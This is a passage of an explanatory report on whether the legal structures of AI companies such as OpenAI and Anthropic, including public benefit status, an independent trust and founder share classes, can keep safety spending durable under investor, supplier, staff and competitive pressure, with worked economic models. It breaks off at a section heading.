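# Corporate structure and the durability of safety investment in AI companies

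## Safety-oriented corporate structures and the pressures on them

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have unusual legal structures, which their founders chose to make the company serve something besides profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, answers to a nonprofit foundation. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, lets a trust with no financial stake in the company choose most of its board. Safety work takes money and time, and a company with impatient investors and close rivals has reasons to cut it. People who study these structures disagree about whether they can prevent such cuts. Some think a well-designed structure can, some think commercial pressure will override any structure, and others think independent overseers can wreck the mission they are meant to protect.

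Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock market debut. The new pressure to deliver profits will test the company's founding commitment to put humanity's benefit first, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). It is too early to know how the listing will affect safety spending.

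### Who controls an ordinary company

Shareholders supply a company's money in exchange for a claim on its profits and, usually, the right to elect its board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. The chief executive handles the rest. Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, is usually read as requiring directors to ultimately pursue value for shareholders.

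*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms typically invest in young technology companies. They buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights. They also insist on board seats and often end up with most of the votes. Through the board they influence the hiring and firing of senior managers, pay, the budget and any sale of the company. If growth disappoints, the next investors may demand a new board. Investors can therefore replace the people who spend their money, and safety-oriented structures try to weaken that power.

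Directors' legal duties may matter less than founders have supposed. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already put safety ahead of this year's profit if they can plausibly present the choice as good for long-term value, and that courts rarely second-guess them. If he is right, the power to appoint and dismiss directors matters more than the wording of their duties.

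### The departures from it

A nonprofit has no owners and may not pay out its surplus to those who control it. When it is the parent of a business, it appoints the directors whom investors would otherwise elect. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI's equity but can appoint and remove every director. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold all of that 26%, because its control rests on a separate class of share.

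A capped-profit company limits what investors and staff can earn from their stakes. OpenAI used this form until its restructuring in October 2025. Weiss doubts that caps do much, because large technology companies often invest to get early access to new models, which a cap on returns does not limit. A cap also gives owners less reason to give up value today for a larger gain later, including the gain that might come from stricter safety standards.

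A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Only sizeable shareholders can enforce this duty in court. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its stated benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." Shareholders still choose a PBC's directors unless the company adds some other arrangement.

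Anthropic added an independent trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake and hold shares that serve only to elect directors. The LTBT has room for five trustees and can generally appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees and the directors appointed by the OpenAI Foundation are mission guardians, meaning that investors do not choose them and they can put the company's mission ahead of profit.

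Special share classes give some holders more votes than their financial stake would carry, and others fewer or none. Founders commonly use them to keep control after a listing, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have done so with a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces the idea to the heads of Meta and SpaceX.

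By contrast, Musk's own AI company, xAI, started as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The change drew so little notice that a year later Fortune (2025) still named xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. By February 2026, xAI had become a subsidiary of SpaceX (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of ten-vote shares that elects a majority of the board, and Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* puts Musk's share of the votes at 85%.

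The five companies stood as follows in late November 2026.

| Company | Legal form | Who chooses most of the board | Stock market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC with a nonprofit parent | OpenAI Foundation | Private |
| Anthropic | PBC with an independent trust | LTBT | Listed November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders hold about half the votes | Alphabet is listed |
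| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through special shares | Listed |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Elon Musk, through special shares | SpaceX listed June 2026 |

Founder control is thus common in the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in that people not elected by the founders or investors can choose most of each company's board.

### What safety investment consists of

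Safety investment is the money, computing power, and staff time a company devotes to making its AI systems safer, plus the revenue it forgoes or delays to do so. A corporate structure may protect one of these but not another.

Funding is probably the easiest part of safety investment to protect at present. At the end of June 2026, before its listing, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company with that much money can easily pay for outside audits and safety researchers' salaries.

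Safety work competes with commercial work for computing power, because chips that run a safety experiment cannot at the same time train the next model or serve a customer. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warned investors that it competes for computing power with much richer companies and may fall behind if it allocates its own supply badly. Safety teams draw on that same limited supply. Staff time is also scarce. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and a researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour in a model could be improving the product instead.

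Delaying a release is the most expensive form of safety investment and the hardest to see, because no budget has a line for it and it appears only when someone decides not to release something. A company that holds a model back for a month of further testing may lose sales and permanently lose customers to a rival. For scale, Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week.

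### Control of the board and control of spending

The LTBT has only indirect influence over how Anthropic allocates computing power and staff. It elects the directors, who oversee a chief executive, whose managers divide up those resources. The trust will not run day-to-day operations. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board, even on whether to release a dangerous model.

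OpenAI's arrangements are more explicit about release. Its chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough. A Safety and Security Committee within the nonprofit can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted the committee's authority in a memorandum with California's attorney general. That authority does not determine how much computing power a safety team gets in an ordinary month, and a team that has had too little all year will have less to tell the committee when a release comes up.

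Boards approve budgets, so guardians who control a board could in principle set spending too, but to do it well they would need to know what the managers know. Weiss regards this as a weakness of the whole approach, since outsiders may have fewer conflicts of interest than founders but make worse decisions because they have less information.

### Where the pressure comes from

Weiss points to informal levers, such as capital, computing power and knowledge, that give investors, large technology companies and founders influence regardless of the voting rules. Even guardians who care only about the public interest may give way if the company would otherwise fail.

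The most familiar pressure comes from the need for new funding. An investor without a vote can decline to invest, or ask for changes first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company", though he added that its mission was a reason not to become one. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion more in late 2026. Anthropic needs new investors less for now. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised more than $107 billion from the listing and from private share sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

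Suppliers of computing power may now have the stronger hold on Anthropic. By the end of September 2026, it had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, although revenue has been growing very fast. The commitments include $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity, while its own customers mostly pay for what they use. If growth slows, these fixed payments could strain the company's cash and raise the risk of default. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this among the risks in the prospectus. A long pause for safety would slow growth and could therefore cause the same problems.

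Google and Amazon supply Anthropic with computing power but also compete with it by selling their own AI models. Google owns close to 10% of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Those shares carry no votes, but this does not limit what the two companies charge for computing power or whom they serve first. Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports.

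Employees who own shares have a direct interest in the share price, and they can threaten to leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, and he returned within days. Fan and Nguyen quote the employees' letter, which accused the board of incompetence and did not mention the value of anyone's shares, so the episode is better evidence of the staff's power than of their motives. Anthropic's listing should make thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Staff can also press a company to maintain its safety work, since people who joined for that work may quit if the company drops it.

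Customers also create pressure both for and against safety investment. They want the most capable model at the lowest price, and businesses can switch supplier. But they also dislike products that misbehave, and Anthropic told investors that failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results. Some safety investment therefore pays for itself, and any sensible company would make it whatever its legal form. Safety-oriented structures matter for the rest of the investment, which protects people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

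Competition makes safety investment harder to sustain. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, and thezvi reads the document as a statement that Anthropic will not slow development on its own.

A stock market listing also puts pressure on Anthropic through its public share price. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so they have little hope of replacing the management, but they can sell their shares. A falling price makes it more expensive to raise capital and lowers the value of employees' shares. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status might lead some investors to discount the shares. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, which does not suggest a heavy discount, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

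### What would count as lasting

To sustain safety investment in a testable sense, a company would have to keep the share of its money, computing power and staff that goes to safety roughly stable as it grows, and accept a costly delay when safety and profit conflict.

The share of chips given to safety research matters because the total can be misleading in a growing company. If a developer gives a tenth of its chips to safety research, then increases its chips tenfold but only triples the number for safety research, the share falls to 3%. Even a stable share is a rough measure, because some safety work costs about the same at any scale, and the same share could be too small for much more dangerous models.

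A delayed release is evidence that a safety-oriented structure matters only if the delay hurts the company and a company with an ordinary structure would have refused it. Postponing a release because the product is faulty, or because lawyers fear a ruinous lawsuit, is ordinary prudence. Weiss similarly asks that these structures change decisions, so that safety gets attention it would otherwise lack. If Google DeepMind and Meta hold back models as often and at similar cost, the trust and the foundation probably don't explain the delays. Good years are also weak evidence. Anthropic has so far raised money from eager investors, and a structure could look sturdy for as long as that lasts.

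Outsiders have little information with which to assess any of this. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company like OpenAI is governed because "they're not required to make very much public." Now that Anthropic has listed, it must publish accounts every quarter, but accounting rules do not require it to report safety spending separately, so safety's share of spending could shrink for years before outsiders noticed.

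## The case that structure can keep safety spending durable

A customer who buys access to an AI model cannot see how much work went into making it safe. Families face a similar problem when they pay a nursing home for care they cannot watch. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this problem contract failure in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). A contract does little to protect buyers who cannot judge what they are getting, and a seller who keeps the profits gains by skimping. Managers of a nonprofit gain less from skimping because the nondistribution constraint bars a nonprofit from paying out its surplus to those who control it. Buyers who know this have a reason to trust the nonprofit.

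The argument that legal structure can protect safety spending rests on the idea that a founder who gives up some profit or power early on can make a promise that people will still believe later, when breaking it would be profitable.

### Why a selfish founder might give up profit

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) asked in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* why a purely self-interested founder would accept such a constraint. In their model, she chooses a legal form, sells one unit of a good, and decides how well to make it only after she is paid. The buyer may notice poor quality but cannot prove it in court.

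Buyers would pay a price z for a good that meets the standard they want, q*. They pay m less for each unit by which they expect its quality, q, to fall short. Making the good costs c(q), and each extra unit of quality costs more than the last. The founder also suffers a loss of b for each unit of shortfall, from a damaged reputation or a bad conscience.

In a for-profit firm, the founder keeps whatever she does not spend on quality. She raises quality until one more unit of it would cost her b, so c′(q) = b.

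In a nonprofit she cannot take the surplus home and can spend it only on perquisites, such as better offices or shorter hours. A dollar of those is worth only d to her, where d is less than one. Skimping therefore gains her less than it would in a for-profit firm, but hurts her reputation and conscience just as much. She improves the product until d × c′(q) = b, which is a higher quality than she would choose in a for-profit firm. Buyers foresee this and pay more from the start.

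For a worked example, let c(q) = q²/2, b = 4, d = 0.8, q* = 6, z = 80 and m = 20.

| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality the founder chooses | 4 | 5 |
| Price buyers pay | 40 | 60 |
| Cost of production | 8 | 12.5 |
| Surplus | 32 | 47.5 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | 32 | 38 |
| Cost to reputation or conscience | 8 | 4 |
| Founder's final gain | 24 | 34 |

Giving up the right to profit leaves the founder better off by 10. But this depends on how much buyers care about quality. If m is 10, the for-profit founder ends up with 44 and the nonprofit founder with 42, so the founder does better by keeping the right to profit.

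It also depends on how profitable the business is. If m is 20 but z rises to 200, the for-profit form is better, by 144 to 130, because perquisites are a poor way to enjoy a very large surplus. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. OpenAI's history fits that prediction. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in promised donations, as Weiss recounts, and changed its business model in 2019, although its need for capital may explain the change just as well.

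The promise is also worth little if the founder can take it back. If she sells as a nonprofit for 60, converts to a for-profit, and delivers a quality of 4, she ends up with 44 instead of 34. Buyers who expected this would pay only 40, and she would be back at 24. Glaeser and Shleifer think American nonprofits can make a fairly credible promise because the law restricts what a converted firm may do with its profits. An AI company's structure needs to be similarly hard to undo.

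### Doubts about the theory

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than other firms. It criticises Hansmann's followers for comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. The worked example shows one way such a comparison can mislead, since it assumes both founders are equally bothered by poor quality. If the nonprofit's founder were less bothered (b = 3), she would stop at a quality of 3.75, below the for-profit firm's 4.

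Evidence from hospitals does not settle the matter. Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge that researchers have sometimes had trouble finding any difference in quality between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. They reply that the theory concerns the kind of quality that is hard to measure. That is a fair answer, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

A good reputation might also sustain safety spending, without any special legal form. *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations* (2014) notes that strong enough market penalties should, in theory, keep quality high in any kind of firm. *The organization of social enterprise* (2026) cites Compartamos and BancoSol, for-profit institutions that expanded access to capital in developing countries without a nondistribution constraint. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that reputation and competition are usually enough, but they expect nonprofit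 status to matter where poor quality does great harm and customers cannot easily leave. AI fits the first condition better than the second, since businesses can switch to another model.

### From buyers to bystanders

The people a dangerous AI system might harm are often not its customers. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, buyers reward a trustworthy seller by paying more, but bystanders buy nothing and so can't reward the seller this way.

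In September 2023, Anthropic based its case for the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) on externalities, the costs and benefits of a company's activity that fall on outsiders. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the costs and benefits of dealing with it, but the general public cannot. Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance serves the public worse as externalities grow, and that AI could create larger externalities than any before.

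Anthropic responded by relying on trustees with no financial stake, not by giving up profit. Glaeser and Shleifer note that nonprofits often do something similar by appointing board members who care little for perquisites, but nonprofits are also bound by the nondistribution constraint.

In the worked example, guardians could achieve as much as the nondistribution constraint does. If a for-profit founder risks dismissal for cutting corners, and that risk raises b from 4 to 5, she chooses a quality of 5, just as the nonprofit founder does. But the threat works only if the guardians find out that she has cut corners, whereas the constraint makes cutting corners less rewarding even when nobody notices. A company that relies on guardians alone therefore has to keep them well informed.

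The constraint still binds the OpenAI Foundation, but other investors and staff own most of OpenAI and can profit freely. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That should reduce their personal gain from higher profits, though a founder who wants to give more to charity still has a reason to earn more.

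Defenders of these structures can cite four ways they might protect safety spending. The law can permit directors to forgo profit, and investors can lose the power to replace those directors. The terms can attract investors and staff who accept them, and customers may pay for safety.

### Permission to forgo profit

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman write that Anthropic's first step was to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). The three lawyers, who advised the company on the trust's design, say this status allows it to pursue its mission alongside profit.

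Section 362 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires a PBC to name its public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter. Section 365 contains the balancing duty and protects directors who try to carry it out. A director meets the duty by making an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

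Suppose Anthropic's directors delayed a model by three months for more testing, knowing that shareholders would never recover the lost sales. A shareholder who sued would have to show that no sensible person could have agreed with the decision. Few such claims are likely to succeed.

Weiss considers this protection largely unnecessary, since ordinary directors can appeal to long-term value. He adds that shareholders can promise in advance not to sue, and that such lawsuits are rare among start-ups because suing would damage an investor's reputation. He is probably right about most safety spending. PBC status is more useful when directors cannot honestly claim that shareholders will ever benefit, for instance because the people harmed would be strangers who could not trace the harm to the company. It may also help when a company is for sale. Delaware courts generally expect directors who sell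 control of an ordinary company to seek the best price, whereas a PBC's directors have grounds to refuse a higher bid from a careless buyer.

Anthropic's warnings to investors also help protect its safety spending. In its draft prospectus, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anyone who bought shares after reading this warning would struggle to claim later that the cost surprised them.

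But the prospectus also protects directors who do too little. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose."

### Whether anyone can enforce the duty

The main objection to PBC status is that it allows safety spending without requiring it. Section 365 requires directors to balance three interests but does not specify how much weight each should get, so a board could defend halving the safety budget after a careful discussion in much the same way as doubling it.

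Members of the public cannot challenge a cut to safety spending. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Under section 367, shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares.

Anthropic's listing therefore made it far easier to qualify. Reuters reported a valuation of about $2 trillion before the sale, which would have made a 2% stake worth about $40 billion. At the first day's closing price, about 20,600 shares are enough, and a charity or small fund that cares about AI safety could buy them.

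Winning would be much harder, because under a 2020 amendment to Delaware law, a director without a conflict of interest does not act disloyally or in bad faith merely by failing to strike the right balance, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Many charters excuse directors from paying damages for failings that involve neither disloyalty nor bad faith. In such a company, a shareholder could hope for at most a court order to change course.

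No Delaware court appears to have ordered a PBC's directors to spend more on the company's stated benefit, or to have held them liable for neglecting it. Few PBCs have been close to Anthropic's size, and Head Topics describes the law for companies worth trillions as largely uncharted. It also notes that Anthropic's filings give the company wide latitude to decide what benefits society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the outlet the real test will come when the public benefit is costly.

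Shareholders would also need evidence, and the law entitles them to little. Under section 366, a PBC must send them a statement at least every two years with the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress, the relevant facts, and an assessment of how the company did. The board chooses the standards. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless the charter or bylaws require it. A company could comply without giving a figure for safety spending.

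A PBC can also give up its status. Before 2020, Delaware required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. Since the 2020 amendments, the ordinary rule for charter changes has applied, so the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting power approves it. A company can set a higher threshold in its charter. Anthropic's founders already control a majority of the vote, so under the ordinary rule the board would be the main obstacle to dropping PBC status.

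Anthropic said in 2023 that public benefit corporation (PBC) status let directors weigh the public interest but did not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to serve it. The company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to give them one.

### Directors whom investors cannot replace

Ordinary companies often pay their directors in shares, so a director who backs an expensive safety measure risks losing some wealth as well as a board seat. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which the company described as "a different kind of stockholder", can choose most of the board. A director there therefore has less reason to fear dismissal for approving a costly delay and more reason to fear it for approving a dangerous release.

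The design is also meant to keep the trustees independent. Anthropic chose the first trustees, but Morley and colleagues explain that sitting trustees appoint later ones, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital choose their successors. The trustees may ask the company for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

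This is probably the strongest of the four mechanisms, because it works before any harm is done and does not depend on a court. Directors can lose their seats over a budget cut that no judge would overturn. Defenders can also cite ordinary businesses that foundations have long controlled, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

How long the mechanism lasts depends on how easily others can remove it. Anthropic included a kill switch, a rule that lets a specified vote of founders or shareholders remove the mission guardians' powers. In the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues defend this as a safeguard for shareholders in a novel arrangement. Anthropic argued that people rarely get such a design right the first time. It planned to raise the required majority as the trust gained power, so that the promise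 would become harder to break as the stakes rose. A kill switch resembles the founder's option to convert in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, and a higher required majority makes the promise more valuable.

Anthropic expected the trustees to concern themselves with extreme events, and to make sure the company's leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks or protect those models from hostile governments. The case for the trust is therefore stronger for rare, expensive decisions, such as delaying a release, than for everyday budgets, which the trustees can influence only by choosing directors who care about those budgets.

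### Investors and staff who accept the terms

A company that announces in advance that it may put safety ahead of profit gives impatient investors a reason to stay away. Those who invest anyway should resist less when the company follows through. Glaeser and Shleifer similarly argue that a founder's willingness to give up profit is evidence of her priorities, because giving up profit is easier for someone who cares more about quality than money.

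They also argue that employees may commit more to a nonprofit because its owners have less reason to exploit them later. An AI company's mission could attract safety researchers in the same way, which would make staff resist cuts more strongly. Anthropic's Class E shares, as thezvi explains, give employees votes on special matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which favours staff who have given something up.

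Selection works less well on investors. If the terms had put off people who cared only about money, Anthropic's shares should have sold at a discount, and the first day's trading showed little sign of one. Some buyers may have valued the mission, but many probably bought for the growth and thought the safety commitments would cost them little. Anthropic may have encouraged that belief. Thezvi reads the prospectus as Anthropic trying to sound like a normal company by playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

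Another problem, according to Weiss, is that unusual structures make a start-up less attractive to venture capital firms, which are used to having control. He thinks only a few elite start-ups have enough bargaining power to impose them. Those start-ups have such good prospects that even investors with no interest in safety will accept almost any terms.

The screening also weakens once shares trade freely, since later buyers may never have thought about the mission. But they cannot outvote the founders, and the Los Angeles Times complains that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. That appeals to people who want safety spending to last, though it also leaves shareholders who want more of it with little influence.

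### Safety that customers pay for

Safety spending would need little legal protection if customers rewarded it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand.

Anthropic argued more broadly in 2023 that useful safety research requires work on the most capable models, which sales help pay for. It argued that commercial success also gives it a chance to start what it calls a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. On this view, profit and safety support each other in most daily decisions, and the trust matters mainly when they conflict.

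If customers do pay for safety, corporate structure could strengthen the effect. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, buyers pay more for quality they cannot verify when the seller's legal form gives them reason to expect it. A bank that cannot inspect Anthropic's safety testing might pay more for Claude if it trusts the people who oversee the company. The extra revenue would then help fund the safety spending that the structure protects.

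Customers pay mainly for their own safety. A bank wants a model that keeps its data private and follows instructions. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon, and it is worse off if those tests delay a product it wants to use.

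## The case that commercial pressure overrides structure

Customers pay mainly for their own protection, so the money to protect everyone else has to come out of profit. Shareholders might accept lower profit, since most are ordinary people or funds that invest for them, and many ordinary people already pay extra for free-range chicken or an electric car. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) argue that companies owned by such people would still neglect the harm those companies cause because of what they call amoral drift, the tendency of market pressure to push a company away from social aims that its own shareholders may share.

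### A takeover that most shareholders would reject

Suppose a company has a million shareholders with one share each, and each share is worth $100 while the managers run the business carefully. A bidder who cares only about money offers $105 a share because he could make each share worth $110 by running the business carelessly. This would raise the company's value by $10 million but do $30 million of harm to strangers, so the takeover would leave society $20 million worse off.

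Hart and Zingales assume that people care somewhat about harm, but only harm they feel responsible for, and only in proportion to their stake. One share's portion of the harm is $30. A shareholder who gives harm to strangers half the weight of her own money would count that as $15. She would vote on the bid as if her vote decided the outcome, since that is the only case in which it matters. Because the $15 exceeds her $5 gain, she would vote no. So would anyone who gives harm more than a sixth of the weight of their own money.

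But the bidder asks for shares instead of votes. He promises to buy every share offered to him, and to force out the remaining holders at $102 once he owns more than half. If our shareholder sells and the bid fails, she has $105 and can buy her share back for $100. If she refuses and the bid succeeds, she gets only $102. Selling therefore leaves her at least $3 better off whatever the others do. She would refuse out of conscience only if she thought her single share had more than a one-in-five chance of deciding the outcome, and among a million holders the chance is close to zero.

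Every shareholder can reason this way, so the bidder wins control even though the company's owners would have voted against him. A board that expects this has a reason to abandon its careful policy before a bidder takes over and ends it.

Nobody has a similar reason to buy a careless company and make it careful. A well-meaning buyer would have to pay $110 a share for a business that would be worth $100 a share after the change, losing $10 a share, or $10 million in total. Each potential buyer would rather someone else paid. Hart and Zingales therefore expect takeovers only to make companies less careful.

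### What the result depends on

The example works only if shareholders are scattered and decide separately, the bidder can punish those who hold out, and people excuse themselves from harm they barely affect. Hart and Zingales cite some evidence for the last condition. In one experiment, between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser might be calling, which suggests that people avoid moral choices when they can.

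Other moral views give different results. A shareholder who judges actions only by their consequences would still sell, because her sale changes almost nothing. One who followed Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only as she would want everyone to act would refuse, since $5 does not make up for a $15 burden. Hart and Zingales doubt that many people are so strict, because people do shirk at work and overcharge for used cars.

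Delaware courts have also made it very hard to force out the remaining holders at a much lower price. Many companies can use a poison pill, a defence that in practice requires a hostile bidder to win a shareholder vote first, and our shareholder would vote no. Hart and Zingales accept that the United States no longer has an unrestricted takeover market. They think some drift may continue because directors and fund managers believe the law requires them to maximise the share price, a belief Hart and Zingales consider wrong.

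The result does not hold when shareholders cannot sell control. If someone bought every Anthropic share on the Nasdaq, the founders would still have a majority of the general vote, and the trustees could still choose most of the directors. At OpenAI, the foundation would still appoint the whole board. Amoral drift in its original form therefore threatens neither company.

Hart and Zingales considered several ways a founder could protect a company's social aims, and they had doubts about most of them. They questioned whether benefit corporations would succeed, because courts would struggle to enforce a mission statement. An article in Lawfare expresses the same doubt but describes the custom-built structures at OpenAI and Anthropic as more promising. Hart and Zingales also discussed a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors. They thought this worked well in charities, which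 mostly decide where to give money, but less well in businesses, where it can protect incompetent managers.

In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) observed that shareholders were sometimes pressing companies to do things that might lower their market value. Hart and Zingales preferred to let shareholders vote on company policy. OpenAI and Anthropic instead limited what shareholders can decide, which also weakens shareholders who care about more than money.

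### Pressure without votes

A board that shareholders cannot remove still depends on employees and suppliers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls them "superstakeholders" when they own a stake in the company's future profits and provide something it cannot do without. A small shareholder who dislikes a decision can do little except sell, but a research team can walk out and a cloud computing firm can withhold chips.

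AI companies create superstakeholders because, like other young companies, they are short of cash and pay people partly in shares. Employees on a plain salary and suppliers waiting for payment usually prefer caution, since they lose out if the company fails and gain little if it succeeds. Shares give them part of the gains from success, which makes risks more attractive. In February 2024, OpenAI let staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Employees who expect gains like that have a reason to resist a board that puts those gains in doubt. They can also quit with little risk because rivals want to hire them.

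Suppliers can be just as hard to defy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company's work. Microsoft had also invested in OpenAI, and its share price fell when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Weiss adds that such investors can make money from their commercial dealings with a start-up, so a cap on their returns may not stop them from seeking profit.

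*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against shareholders when the greater danger came from staff and suppliers. Its main evidence is that pressure from both groups quickly brought Altman back to OpenAI after the board fired him. It presents its explanation of their motives as speculation. That dispute was about who should run OpenAI, so it shows that staff and a supplier can defeat a board, but not that they would use that power to cut safety spending.

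Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor who studies how companies are run, makes a broader argument about the profit motive in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). According to Gatti's *What Corporate Governance for AI?* (Jotwell, 2024), Tallarita thought Microsoft could have more or less bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders by hiring Altman and key colleagues. Rules that restrain a company no longer apply to employees who leave, so strict rules can simply move the work elsewhere.

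Tallarita also expects a company with an airtight ban on pursuing profit to raise less money than rivals that leave the question vague. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (2023) quotes him as saying that "no corporate planner has come up with" watertight protection against amoral drift. He thinks that making safety profitable is the best hope for private control of AI safety, and that governments will have to deal with catastrophic risks.

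Anthropic's commitments are far from strict. Its directors have wide discretion, and the 2023 design of its trust included a kill switch. Investors may have paid so much in its record-breaking share sale because the terms were vague, in which case the sale would not refute Tallarita's prediction about money. This defence of Tallarita is plausible but rather too convenient, since one could call the terms vague at almost any company that raises a lot of money.

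Funding gives investors influence even when they have no votes. They usually fund a young company in stages, with each payment meant to last until the next milestone. The company must then persuade them to invest again, and a refusal may hurt it far more than it hurts them. Weiss notes that founders have similar influence when the company cannot replace their knowledge. A board may have the legal right to dismiss such a founder, but it cannot safely do so if investors and senior staff would leave too.

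Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, are also wary of companies that "ostensibly" combine the profit motive with a commitment to the public interest. One weakness of these hybrids is that the people appointed to guard the mission usually bring no money. A director from an investment firm who dislikes a plan can offer to fund a different one, whereas a director appointed by trustees can refuse the plan but the company still has to pay its bills. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company and no fund to cover the cost of a delay.

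The OpenAI Foundation is much richer, which may make it harder to cut off from funds, but its 26% stake in OpenAI would probably lose value in a costly delay. It also plans to spend income from the company on charity, starting with a $25 billion commitment that includes health programmes and disease research. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg point out in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that this brings the Foundation's interests closer to those of investors, because both benefit when OpenAI makes money.

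### From a funding round to a smaller safety budget

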